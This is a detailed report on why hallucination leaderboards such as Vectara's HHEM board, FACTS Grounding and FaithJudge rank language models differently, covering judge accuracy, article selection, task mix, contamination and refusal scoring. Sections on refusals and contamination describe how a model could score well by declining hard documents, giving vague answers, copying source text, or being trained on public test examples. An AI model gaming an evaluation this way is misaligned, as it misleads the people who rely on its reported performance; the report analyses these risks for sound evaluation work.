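Tamber and colleagues compared judges that check a summary as a whole with judges that check it claim by claim. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on hallucinated and sound summaries, for which guessing gives 50%. Splitting FaithBench summaries into claims raised HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracy from 52.6% to 66.7%. On summaries of meetings, it lowered the figure from 69.4% to 60.9%. (The FaithBench improvement may be flattering, since whole-summary verdicts from HHEM-2.1-Open helped determine which difficult articles went into the collection.)

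Bao and colleagues also found that RAGAS and TruLens, two tools that use GPT-4o to check claims separately, were better at detecting that a summary contained an error than at finding the sentence responsible. On whole FaithBench summaries, RAGAS had the highest balanced accuracy of all the detectors tested, 62%, and TruLens had 61%. On individual sentences, both scored about 50% against the human labels, no better than guessing.

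Scoring by claim would also reward padding. If one of a summary's five claims is false, its error rate is 20%. Adding 15 safe claims would cut the rate to 5%, but a reader could still rely on the false one.

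## How do the source documents and tasks change the ranking?

Vectara's board and FACTS Grounding give models different documents and tasks, so they could rank models differently even with the same judge, prompts and definition of an error. Harder documents tend to raise every model's failure rate, but they change the order only if they are harder for some models than for others. For example, a model that handles news well and legal texts badly will rank higher on a board with more news.

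### What the models have to read

| | Vectara, old articles | Vectara, new articles | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | News and encyclopedia passages | Articles and reference texts from ten fields | Web documents and sets of reviews, from fields such as finance, retail, medicine and law |
| Length | Median of about 217 words | 50 to 24,000 words | Mean of 2,500 tokens, very roughly 1,600 to 1,900 words |
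| Difficulty | Some passages designed to cause errors | 3,792 low-complexity and 3,939 high-complexity articles | No requests that need mathematics, expert knowledge or complex reasoning |
| Task | Summarization | Summarization | Question answering, summarization and rewriting |

The range of lengths for Vectara's new articles comes from DEV.co, a secondary source.

Vectara took its old articles from six research collections. According to Bao and colleagues, 27% came from XSum-Factuality, which uses BBC news, and 37% came from FEVER and VitaminC together, two collections for testing fact-checking systems on Wikipedia text. The remaining 36% came from three collections for studying errors in summaries. In the notes to its table of 12 August 2025, Vectara describes the articles as mainly from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, which doesn't fit this breakdown.

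Some of the old passages join unrelated facts to trick the model. One states that "Hourglass" is a song by the electronic duo Disclosure and that *Hourglass* is an album by James Taylor. GPT-4o's summary put Disclosure's song on Taylor's album. Another passage has a biography of Brad Wilk, the drummer of Rage Against the Machine, followed by a sentence about a German metal band called Rage. Mistral 7B confused the two bands and wrote that the passage was wrong. These passages test whether a model can keep similar names apart, a skill that may matter less for a long article about one subject.

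The new articles cover technology, stocks, sports, science, politics, medicine, law, finance, education and business. Vectara's example of a low-complexity article is a news article about panic attacks. Its high-complexity example is part of a chip manual that explains how the states of 16 pins determine how a device starts up. A model summarizing this excerpt has to leave out most of the detail without linking a pin to the wrong function.

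FACTS also includes technology documents, but it excludes questions that require mathematics or expert knowledge, as well as questions about a text's tone or its author's intent. Jacovi and colleagues also checked every example by hand and removed documents that had become unreadable when converted from PDF.

### Complexity, length and field

Vectara found consistently higher hallucination rates on high-complexity articles than on low-complexity ones. Rates also tended to rise with article length. Some fields had higher average rates than others, though the pattern varied between models.

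These comparisons are useful because the prompt and the judge stay the same. They also show why a model has no single hallucination rate, even on one board. Suppose a model fails on 5% of low-complexity articles and 15% of high-complexity ones. Vectara has nearly equal numbers of each, so the model's overall rate would be about 10%. If only a fifth of the articles were high-complexity, the rate would be 7%.

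Hallucination rates may be higher for longer articles partly because the summaries are longer. Vectara's 20% limit allows 43 words for a 217-word article and 1,000 words for a 5,000-word one, and a longer summary gives a model more chances to make an error. HHEM may also make more mistakes on long texts, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean that models are more likely to get any given statement wrong when the article is long.

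Bao and colleagues, however, found that some models had higher rates of unwanted hallucinations on the shortest passages in FaithBench, where the models often added information that the source did not contain. Few FaithBench passages are longer than 400 words, while Vectara's new articles can be many times that length. Rates could fall as passages grow to a few hundred words and rise again in much longer documents. FaithBench is also small and consists of difficult cases, so its pattern may not hold for ordinary short articles.

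### The same models on Vectara's old and new articles

Several models appear both in the August 2025 table and in the results for the new articles three months later.

| Model | Old articles | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning) to 4.9% (minimal) | above 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 5.6% (second-hand) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
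| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.2% | 11.8% (second-hand) |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's hallucination rate rose by only 0.4 points, while the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at least quadrupled and Grok 4's at least doubled. Flash-Lite was joint 44th in the August table but had the lowest rate in the launch results. Part of its rise in the ranking could be because Vectara left out older models that it believed few people still used.

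GPT-5 and Flash-Lite may have switched order between the old and new articles. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5 was 1.5 points better than Flash-Lite on the old articles, slightly more than the combined margin of error. It was at least 6.7 points worse on the new ones. However, Vectara doesn't state which reasoning setting it used for the new test, and at its minimal setting GPT-5 was already behind Flash-Lite on the old articles. The reversal between gpt-oss-120b and Flash-Lite is also uncertain because their old rates were only half a point apart.

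If the second-hand figures are right, the rates for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 both rose to about 2.8 times their old level, and the two models stayed in the same order. A general increase in difficulty could explain this, but not why Flash-Lite's rate hardly changed.

Vectara also changed the task prompt and the version of HHEM, so the documents may not be the cause. Flash-Lite might follow the new rules on length and inference better than other models, or the new HHEM might score its style more favourably. Vectara has published the old summaries, so it could run the new HHEM on them to measure the effect of the new version. It could then have the same models summarize the old articles with the new prompt. Any remaining difference would come mainly from the articles.

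### How the mix of tasks changes the order

FaithJudge gives better evidence about tasks because the same judge, o3-mini-high, checks answers to several kinds of request. In the first version of their paper, Tamber and colleagues list the number of hallucinated or invalid answers from 12 models in each of four groups. The business records in the data-to-text group come from the Yelp Open Dataset, a public collection from the review site. The last column gives the total for the three groups other than data-to-text.

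| Model | FaithBench summaries (72) | RAGTruth summaries (150) | Questions (139) | Data-to-text (150) | All four (511) | Without data-to-text (361) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (early version) | 18 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 39 (1st) | 33 (2nd) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 52 (2nd) | 32 (1st) |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 27 | 15 | 7 | 12 | 61 (3rd) | 49 (4th) |
| o3-mini-high | 25 | 12 | 9 | 18 | 64 (4th) | 46 (3rd) |
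| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32 | 13 | 8 | 23 | 76 (5th) | 53 (8th) |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 15 | 7 | 30 | 81 (6th) | 51 (joint 6th) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 | 22 | 13 | 19 | 82 (7th) | 63 (10th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 13 | 6 | 33 | 84 (8th) | 51 (joint 6th) |
| Phi-4 | 32 | 12 | 6 | 37 | 87 (joint 9th) | 50 (5th) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31 | 15 | 14 | 27 | 87 (joint 9th) | 60 (9th) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37 | 20 | 13 | 35 | 105 (11th) | 70 (12th) |
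| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 19 | 17 | 77 | 145 (12th) | 68 (11th) |

Removing the data-to-text group reverses the order of 11 of the 66 model pairs, even though the answers and the judge's verdicts stay the same. Gemini 2.0 Flash moves ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro by one answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 rises from joint ninth to fifth, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls from seventh to tenth.

For any two models, A and B, the gap in their overall rates is:

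A's overall rate − B's overall rate = the sum, over all groups, of (the group's share of the answers × the gap between A and B in that group)

If A has a lower rate than B in every group, no change in the shares can put B ahead. If each model leads in at least one group, the shares can decide the order. Claude and Phi-4 are in the second situation:

| Group | Claude's flagged answers minus Phi-4's |
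|---|---|
| FaithBench summaries | −4 |
| RAGTruth summaries | +10 |
| Questions | +7 |
| Data-to-text | −18 |
| Total | −5 |

Claude leads Phi-4 by five answers overall, but only because of the business records. Without them, Claude trails by 13. It gains an average of 0.12 answers on Phi-4 per business record, so the two models would tie if there were about 108 of these records. If Tamber and colleagues had used only 100 and kept the other three groups the same, Phi-4 would probably have finished about one answer ahead.

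Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash depends much less on the number of records. At the rates in the table, 11 business records would be enough to put Pro ahead.

However, some changes in the mix barely affect the ranking. Counting each of the four groups equally would raise the share of FaithBench summaries from 14% to 25%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 7.6% to 9.8%. The order of the 12 models would stay the same, except that a tiny gap would separate Phi-4 and Mistral Small, which currently tie.

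Many of the changes in position are also small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash's one-answer lead is within the margin of error, and so is Claude's 13-answer deficit to Phi-4. But on data-to-text, Claude failed on 12.7% of the business records and Phi-4 on 24.7%, a 12-point gap that exceeds the combined margin of about nine points.

In an early version of the board, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the most failures of the 12 models on RAGTruth's news summaries but the fourth fewest on data-to-text. This matters when comparing Vectara and FACTS because a board that tests only summarization can miss a model's strengths on other tasks.

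### What happens when researchers choose difficult articles

On FaithJudge, the 12 models failed on 40% of the FaithBench summaries but only 10% of the RAGTruth summaries. The way researchers chose the FaithBench articles probably explains much of the gap.

Bao and colleagues ran five automated detectors on summaries from Vectara's old board. They kept an article only if the detectors disagreed about at least seven of its ten summaries. Human annotators then labelled the summaries. The selection was meant to focus their time on cases that software couldn't already settle.

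Removing most of the easy articles from a test raises the hallucination rate. Suppose a model hallucinates on 1% of 900 easy articles and 40% of 100 difficult ones. Its rate would be 4.9% on all 1,000 articles but 40% on the difficult ones alone, even with the same judge.

How a test selects its articles can also affect the ranking. Summaries with obvious mistakes that every detector catches don't count as challenging, so if a model makes such mistakes, the test is less likely to include the articles where it does worst. A model with subtler mistakes doesn't get this advantage. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings apply only to the challenging cases and may not hold for all summaries.

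The RAGTruth groups are not a random sample either, because Tamber and colleagues removed every source whose older annotated answers contained no hallucinations. Including those easier sources would probably lower the failure rates on RAGTruth and widen the gap between the two sets of summaries.

Google also selected difficult questions for two other tests in its FACTS suite. For the web-search test, Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Flash then had the lowest search score of the 15 models tested, 60.0%. The filter may have lowered its rank by removing questions it was certain to do well on, but Flash may also be worse at using a search engine. For FACTS Parametric, the recall test, Cheng and colleagues selected questions using five open-weight models so that the filter would not disadvantage any particular commercial model in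 the ranking. Jacovi and colleagues describe no similar filter for the grounding examples.

### Would another set of similar documents give the same ranking?

Jacovi and colleagues randomly split the FACTS examples into a public half and a private half, with the same kinds of documents and requests balanced across both. Comparing the rankings on the two halves shows how much a ranking can change when only the particular examples change.

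The table gives the version 1 scores before the eligibility check, averaged over the three judges.

| Tested model | Public half | Private half | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.1% | 85.5% | −0.6 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.0% | 86.3% | +1.3 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.3% | 82.2% | −1.1 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 81.5% | −1.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 80.4% | +1.2 points |
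| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78.3% | 72.3% | −6.0 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.4% | 72.9% | +1.5 points |
| o1-preview | 61.5% | 62.7% | +1.2 points |
| o1-mini | 61.4% | 63.7% | +2.3 points |

Most scores barely change. Only three of the 36 pairs of models swap places, and the two models in each of those three pairs are next to each other in both rankings. The particular choice of examples is therefore unlikely to explain a large reversal between FACTS and Vectara.

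Claude 3.5 Haiku is the exception, with lower scores from all three judges on the private half. The gap was largest when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge, at 82.0% on the public half and 74.3% on the private half. That gap is almost twice the combined margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 27 comparisons (nine models and three judges). Haiku is well ahead of GPT-4o mini on the public half but slightly behind it on the private half.

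It is unclear why Haiku fell. Training on the public examples is unlikely to be the cause, because Haiku was already available when Google published them at the board's launch. A developer who tested Haiku only on the public examples would have got too favourable a result.

### Could the models have seen the documents before?

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes material from the test. The FACTS documents come from the internet, so some models may have read them during training. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge this and give three reasons why the test is still useful:

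- People wrote the requests and system instructions specifically for FACTS, so the models hadn't seen those. Answering a new question about a familiar document is also a common use of language models.
- The score measures whether a model keeps to the document, and the first stage of training doesn't optimize for this.
- The developers of all the leading models train them on large amounts of web text, so no model has a special advantage.

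The first reason is strong, because a model that has memorized a report on window-washing robots still has to work out what the user wants to know about them. The second is also reasonable, but familiarity with a document could raise or lower the score. The model might misread the document less often, or it might add true details that it remembers from other pages.

The third reason is weaker because models trained on the web aren't necessarily equally familiar with the test. Their training data may include different pages, and a newer model's data may include documents published after an older model's cut-off date. Cheng and colleagues note that models differ in training data and cut-off dates when they discuss the search test.

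Vectara's old board was easier to train for. Its articles came from public research collections, and Vectara published them alongside the models' summaries. Vectara also released an open version of HHEM that is very similar to the judge used on the board, so a developer could have used it to train a model to score well on those exact articles. The high scores alone don't show that anyone did this. FaithJudge has a similar weakness because its source documents and their annotated answers are public.

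Vectara keeps the list of its new articles private, which makes it much harder to train for the test. But the list can still include public texts. The two examples Vectara published, one from a news site and one from a chip manual, could both have been in a model's training data.

Comparing a model's scores on the public and private halves of FACTS is one way to look for contamination after release. If a developer trains a model on the public examples, its public score should rise more than its private one. At launch, eight of the nine models had public and private scores within 2.3 points of each other, which gives a baseline for later models. The version 2 results from Cheng and colleagues average the two halves, so readers can't use them for this check.

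## What happens to refusals and evasive answers?

A model that refuses to summarize a document can't hallucinate about it, and one that produces almost no content is unlikely to. Every leaderboard needs a rule for such responses, and the rules differ enough to reverse the order of two models.

### Three rules

Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and tracks them through the answer rate. The original board counted any reply of five words or fewer as a refusal, according to Tamber and colleagues. That test is crude, because a polite refusal can run to 20 words and a fair summary of a very short passage could take only five. It would also miss the fixed seven-word refusal in Vectara's new prompt. Vectara doesn't explain in its launch announcement how the new board detects refusals.

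FACTS Grounding counts ineligible responses as inaccurate. In version 1, a response was ineligible only if all three judges rejected it. Cheng and colleagues kept the eligibility check in version 2, with two new judges, but don't state whether both must reject a response.

For simplicity, Tamber and colleagues count invalid answers as hallucinated in FaithJudge, so their published totals combine false claims with failures to answer.

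### One set of responses, two orders

Suppose two models are each asked to summarize 1,000 documents. Model A refuses 150 of them, and the judge flags 34 of its 850 summaries. Model B summarizes all 1,000, and the judge flags 60. To isolate the effect of the refusal rule, the table uses the same documents and verdicts for all three boards.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
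| Vectara: leave refusals out | 34 ÷ 850 = 4.0% | 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6.0% | A |
| FaithJudge: count refusals as hallucinated | 184 ÷ 1,000 = 18.4% | 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6.0% | B |
| FACTS: count refusals as inaccurate (higher is better) | 816 ÷ 1,000 = 81.6% | 940 ÷ 1,000 = 94.0% | B |

FACTS needs its eligibility check because a refusal contains no unsupported claim. A judge that checked only grounding would probably pass all 150 refusals and give model A a score of 96.6%.

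Anyone who has both of Vectara's figures can convert them to the stricter rule:

failure rate with refusals counted = 1 − answer rate × (1 − hallucination rate)

For model A, this is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96, or 18.4%. If its hallucination rate stayed at 4.0%, model A could refuse at most 20 of the 1,000 documents and still beat model B under the stricter rule.

Refusing harder documents may also have helped Model A reach its 4.0% rate. If 30 of B's 60 flagged summaries were of documents that A refused, B would have only 30 flagged summaries on the 850 documents that both models answered, a rate of 3.5%, which is better than A's. B would rank lower on Vectara's board only because it attempted the harder documents.

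Vectara once handled refusals by removing documents that some models had refused to summarize, as eDiscovery Today's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation* (2024) reports. At the time, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo shared the lead with hallucination rates of about 3%. Both had summarized every document, and on the full set Turbo was about 0.3 percentage points worse, according to Vectara's early notes on the leaderboard. That difference is roughly three summaries in 1,000 and could easily be chance. Using only documents that every model summarized makes the comparison fairer, but one model that refuses often can remove many documents from everyone's test, possibly the most difficult ones.

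### How far the rule can move real models

Google reports both accuracy and attempted accuracy for two other tests in its FACTS suite, which cover recall and web search. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Attempted accuracy leaves out the questions the model declines to answer, much as Vectara leaves out refusals.

| Test and model | Questions declined | Accuracy | Attempted accuracy |
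|---|---|---|---|
| Search: Claude Opus 4.1 | 26.9% | 65.0% (11th of 15) | 88.9% (2nd) |
| Search: Gemini 3 Pro | 4.4% | 83.8% (1st) | 87.6% (4th) |
| Recall: GPT-5 mini | 67.6% | 16.0% (14th of 15) | 49.6% (7th) |
| Recall: o3 | 1.9% | 57.0% (4th) | 58.2% (5th) |

Claude Opus 4.1 moves up nine places on the search test when declined questions don't count. Cheng and colleagues note that guessing is the best strategy for plain accuracy, while a model can raise its attempted accuracy by declining when it is unsure. Models don't summarize a document in these tests, and they may decline far less often when they are given the text. But the results show that how declined questions are scored can greatly affect the ranking of models that decline often.

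### Which Vectara ranks depend on the rule?

In Vectara's table of 12 August 2025, which used its old set of articles, Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a hallucination rate of 1.1%, close to the best on the board, but answered only 89.5% of the articles. If the 1.1% applied to everything it answered, counting refusals as failures would give it a failure rate of about 11.5%. GPT-4.1, which had a hallucination rate of 2.0%, would rank above it on that measure if it answered just over 90% of the articles.

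For the new articles, Vectara's chart of the 25 best models includes only those with answer rates of at least 95%. This excludes models that refuse often, but counting refusals as failures could still add almost five points to a listed model's failure rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which leads with a hallucination rate of 3.3%, could have a failure rate of up to 8.1%. Two listed models whose hallucination rates differ by only a few points could therefore change places.

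Refusals are less likely to change the order of models separated by the largest gaps. Even at 8.1%, Flash-Lite would stay ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and the other reasoning models with hallucination rates above 10%. If GPT-4.1's second-hand rate of 5.6% is right, it would have to refuse about 8.5% of the articles to fall level with Gemini 3 Pro, even if Gemini refused none.

### What the FACTS filter changed

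Jacovi and colleagues published the version 1 scores before and after disqualifying ineligible responses. They say this lowered scores by 1% to 5%, but the average scores in their tables fall by only 0.4 to 2.9 points.

| Tested model | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% (1st) | 82.9% (2nd) | 2.9 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6% (2nd) | 83.6% (1st) | 2.0 points |
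| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% (3rd) | 80.0% (3rd) | 2.7 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% (4th) | 79.4% (4th) | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% (5th) | 78.8% (5th) | 1.0 point |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.3% (6th) | 74.2% (6th) | 1.1 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.2% (7th) | 71.0% (7th) | 1.2 points |
| o1-mini | 62.5% (8th) | 62.0% (8th) | 0.5 points |
| o1-preview | 62.1% (9th) | 61.7% (9th) | 0.4 points |

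Only one of the 36 pairs changes order. Gemini 1.5 Flash goes from 0.2 points ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental to 0.7 points behind, and both gaps are within the margin of error.

The four models with the highest scores lost the most when responses were disqualified. Weaker models lost less partly because more of their disqualified responses had already failed for poor grounding, so disqualifying them didn't lower the score further. But this explains only a little of the difference, since Gemini 1.5 Flash lost about 3.4% of its passing responses, compared with 0.6% for o1-preview. Some of the leaders' high grounding scores may have come from responses that avoided the question.

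The filter is also unlikely to explain GPT-4.1's low score in version 2, because the largest average loss in version 1 was much smaller than GPT-4.1's gap to Grok 4. But the new judges could be stricter about eligibility, and Cheng and colleagues don't publish scores from before the filter.

### The odd case of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about one point on the public examples whichever judge assessed its grounding, but its loss on the private examples depended heavily on the judge.

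| Judge | Public: before → after | Private: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.4% → 87.3% | 88.4% → 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% → 71.7% | 73.8% → 67.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.7% → 86.7% | 82.2% → 81.0% |

The three judges' combined verdicts determine eligibility, so the same responses are disqualified in every row. The losses differ because a disqualified response lowers a judge's score only if that judge had marked it as grounded. Gemini 1.5 Pro's loss of 6.4 points equals about 55 of the 859 private responses, and Claude's loss of 1.2 points equals about ten. Claude must therefore have already marked at least 45 of the disqualified responses as ungrounded.

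This fits Claude's scores before the filter. As a judge, it rated its own model 5.5 points lower on the private half than on the public half, a difference of about 47 responses. The other two judges gave similar scores on both halves.

Jacovi and colleagues don't explain the pattern, so any explanation is an inference. Several dozen of the private responses may have been refusals, or blank or cut short by a technical fault. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o might have passed them because they contained no false claims, while Claude, which used a different judge prompt, might have failed them. Chance is a poor explanation, because Google split the examples randomly and Claude lost only about ten responses to the filter on the public half.

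If the filter had lowered Claude's score by one point on the private half too, its final score would have been about 81.2% instead of 79.4%, and it would have finished third, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### How often the judges miss an ineligible response

Before launching version 1, Jacovi and colleagues tested the eligibility judges on 450 human-labelled responses. The published error rates fit a split of 150 in one class and 300 in the other. The paper doesn't name the classes, but the 150 must be the ineligible responses. Otherwise each judge would have rejected most of the eligible ones, which wouldn't fit the small losses on the leaderboard.

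| Judge | Ineligible responses missed, out of 150 | Eligible responses rejected, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94 (63%) | 49 (16%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 111 (74%) | 37 (12%) |
| GPT-4o | 121 (81%) | 16 (5%) |
| All three must agree | at least 121 (81%) | at most 16 (5%) |

The rule in the last row needs GPT-4o's agreement, so it can't catch more than the 29 ineligible responses that GPT-4o caught. If the judges' mistakes were independent, all three would catch only about three of the 150. The real figure is probably higher because some evasions are obvious to every judge.

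The unanimity rule protects good responses but lets most bad ones through. Jacovi and colleagues chose it to keep the score focused on grounding and remove only the worst responses.

The losses on the leaderboard therefore can't be used to tell how often each model avoided the question. The filter may have missed many evasive responses. It may also have rejected some good ones, since wrongly rejecting even 3% of a model's responses could produce a loss as large as Gemini 1.5 Flash's.

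### Vague answers and copied text

In one ineligible example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy. The response says wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, and adds that there are "some challenges too". It uses none of the statistics or case studies in the source document. Every claim in the response is grounded, so only the eligibility check can rule it out.

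Vectara's main board has no such check. The summary "This notice is about ferries to Rathlin Island" leaves out the sailing times in the ferry notice, but it would probably pass, and it would raise the answer rate because it counts as a response. The answer rate therefore helps identify models that refuse difficult articles, but not those that summarize them vaguely. Average summary length might help identify models that often do this, though a short summary can also be a good one.

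FaithJudge's validity check should catch the emptiest summaries, but Tamber and colleagues don't report how accurate that check is. They acknowledge that a model could avoid hallucinations by copying part or all of the article. Vectara's new length limit rules out copying a whole article, but a model could still copy its opening sentences.

A cautious model could produce vague summaries without anyone intending it, and its hallucination rate would be lower in the same way, so none of this shows that developers are gaming the leaderboards.

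### When refusing is the right answer

Vectara instructs the model to refuse if the text is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient. Counting a refusal to summarize a garbled page as a hallucination would penalize the model for following its instructions. Leaving refusals out avoids this, but it also means a model isn't penalized for refusing a readable article. Vectara doesn't report how many refusals were justified.

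On the old board, Vectara reduced one cause of refusals by leaving out articles with objectionable or explicit content. This made the hallucination rates easier to compare, but the board didn't measure how models handle such material.

The stricter FACTS rule suits its own test. The people who wrote the requests had to make sure the document could answer them, and Google removed unreadable documents, so a refusal is nearly always a failure. The same rule could be unfair in a real RAG system, because the search step may return the wrong passage. If a passenger asks the price of taking a car to Rathlin Island and the system retrieves only the ferry notice, the model should reply that the notice doesn't include car fares.

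The version 1 eligibility judges would have trouble assessing that reply because they see only the request and the reply, so they can't check whether the fare was really missing from the source document. Jacovi and colleagues tested all three judges with and without the document and chose the prompt without it for each, because it gave a higher macro-F1. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 92% of the ineligible responses with the document and 74% without it.

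A fairer test of refusals would include some documents that people have checked and labeled as unable to support an answer. The operator could then reward a model for declining those and penalize it for declining the rest.

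## How well do the boards match human annotators, and can outsiders check them?

No published ranking is definitively correct. Hand-checked summaries are the closest thing to a reference, but annotators also disagree, and the set used to compare leaderboards covers only ten models. FaithJudge matches the human ranking more closely than Vectara's main board does. Google has tested the FACTS judges on human-labelled answers, but neither FACTS paper ranks models by human labels.

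### FaithBench as a human reference

FaithBench contains 750 human-labeled summaries, ten for each of its 75 articles. Counting the labels ranks the ten models without an automated judge.

At least two people labelled each summary, and most summaries had a third annotator. Bao and colleagues measured how well the annotators agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

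An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the "consistent" and "unwanted" labels, alpha was 0.748. For separating unwanted summaries from consistent or benign ones, alpha was 0.679, so the annotators disagreed about a third as often as chance would predict. Making "questionable" a third category lowered alpha to 0.58.

These figures come from the preprint's 66 articles and measure agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as zero, even though most of them were experts in hallucination detection. Tamber and colleagues also noticed some wrong labels in FaithBench.

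The human ranking is also imprecise. With all three labels counted, only 19 of the 45 pairs of models differ by more than their combined margin of error, so the order of the other 26 could be due to chance.

### Six inversions and sixteen

Tamber and colleagues compared this human ranking, with all labels counted, with the rankings from FaithJudge and Vectara's main board.

| Ranking | Inversions, out of 45 pairs | Kendall's tau | Share of random orders that would do at least as well |
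|---|---|---|---|
| FaithJudge | 6 | 0.73 | about 1 in 900 |
| Vectara's main board, with HHEM | 16 | 0.29 | about 1 in 7 |

The last two columns are calculated from the inversions. A random order of the ten models would have 22.5 inversions on average. Vectara's board had fewer, but not few enough to rule out chance.

The comparison favours FaithJudge in several ways. Its judge is given the annotators' labels on the other nine summaries of each article, so it can learn the standards it is then scored against. Vectara's ranking comes from a board of about 1,000 articles, while the human ranking covers only 75 difficult ones. Bao and colleagues chose those articles because five detectors, including HHEM, often disagreed about the summaries. When five detectors split three to two, at least two must be wrong, so HHEM was likely to do badly on this set. FaithJudge played no part in the selection.

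Vectara staff also helped to develop both methods and FaithBench itself, so no outside group has confirmed the result.

The count of 16 is also surprisingly high, because the FaithBench preprint described Vectara's ranking as generally in line with the human one, and its table shows only six inversions and two ties when all labels count. The articles added later don't seem to explain the increase, because the preprint's Vectara order has only five inversions against the final FaithBench rates. Vectara's order may have changed since the preprint. The human order could also have changed, because Tamber and colleagues used majority labels, whereas Bao and colleagues used the most severe label from any annotator. Either way, the evidence that FaithJudge ranks models better is weaker than "six against 16" suggests.

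### How accurate are the judges?

Tamber and colleagues also tested judges on individual summaries from four human-labelled collections. These were AggreFact (summaries by older models), TofuEval-MeetingBank (summaries of meetings), RAGTruth's news summaries, and FaithBench.

They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on hallucinated and sound summaries, so guessing gets 50%.

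| Judge, checking whole summaries | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0-Open | 78.9% | 53.4% | 56.5% | 50.5% | 59.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, a larger trained classifier | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| o3-mini-high with a FACTS prompt | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
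| GPT-4o with a FACTS prompt | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o with a step-by-step prompt | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |

GPT-4o had the highest average of any method in this comparison, at 77.4%. HHEM-2.1-Open was the smallest model tested but beat several larger ones.

A judge that makes mistakes at the same rate on every model shrinks the real gaps between them, and balanced accuracy shows by how much:

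reported gap = true gap × (2 × balanced accuracy − 1)

At 77.4% accuracy, a true gap of 10 points between two models appears as 5.5 points. It shrinks to 3.2 points at HHEM-2.1-Open's average of 65.8%, and to half a point at its 52.6% on FaithBench. On articles like those in FaithBench, small differences in how HHEM treats each model's style could therefore easily outweigh real differences in grounding.

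With o3-mini-high as its judge, FaithJudge reached 84.0% balanced accuracy on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% for the same model with a FACTS prompt. These figures exclude all summaries that people labelled benign or questionable. When those count as hallucinated, the scores fall to 77.6% and 65.2%. On each of the three RAGTruth tasks, FaithJudge scored about 85%, four to ten points above the FACTS prompt.

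FaithJudge can still make weak models look better than they are. It flagged fewer summaries by Command R, Mistral and Qwen than annotators had labelled "unwanted", and these models were among those with the most hallucinations in FaithBench.

The current FACTS judges have no results on these four collections. The error rates that Cheng and colleagues measured on their own 320 answers give a balanced accuracy of about 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70% for GPT-5. GPT-4o with its version 1 prompt reached only about 59% on the same answers. Its scores in the table come from different answers, so they don't show that it is a better judge than the other two.

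### What happened when people relabelled RAGTruth

A detector's measured accuracy depends on the human labels, and RAGTruth's original labels missed many errors. In a later project, RAGTruth++, annotators rechecked 408 of RAGTruth's answers and increased the number of marked passages from 86 to 865.

In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 2,675 answers in RAGTruth's test set. They used a language model to find the 1,546 answers where its verdict differed from the original label, and two of the researchers reviewed them all. They found at least one hallucination in each of 676 answers that previously had none marked.

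Many of the new errors are small. In one source, an illness affected 100 people (95 passengers and five crew), but the answer gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another answer changes a plaintiff's name from Joe Doe to John Doe.

The study also tested HHEM on both sets of new labels, with Vectara's usual cut-off of 0.5:

| Relabelled collection | Detector | Flagged answers that were hallucinated (precision) | Hallucinated answers flagged (recall) |
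|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ (408 answers) | HHEM | 100% | 26.9% |
| RAGTruth++ (408 answers) | RT4CHART | 84.5% | 71.8% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance (2,675 answers) | HHEM | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance (2,675 answers) | RT4CHART | 78.1% | 92.0% |

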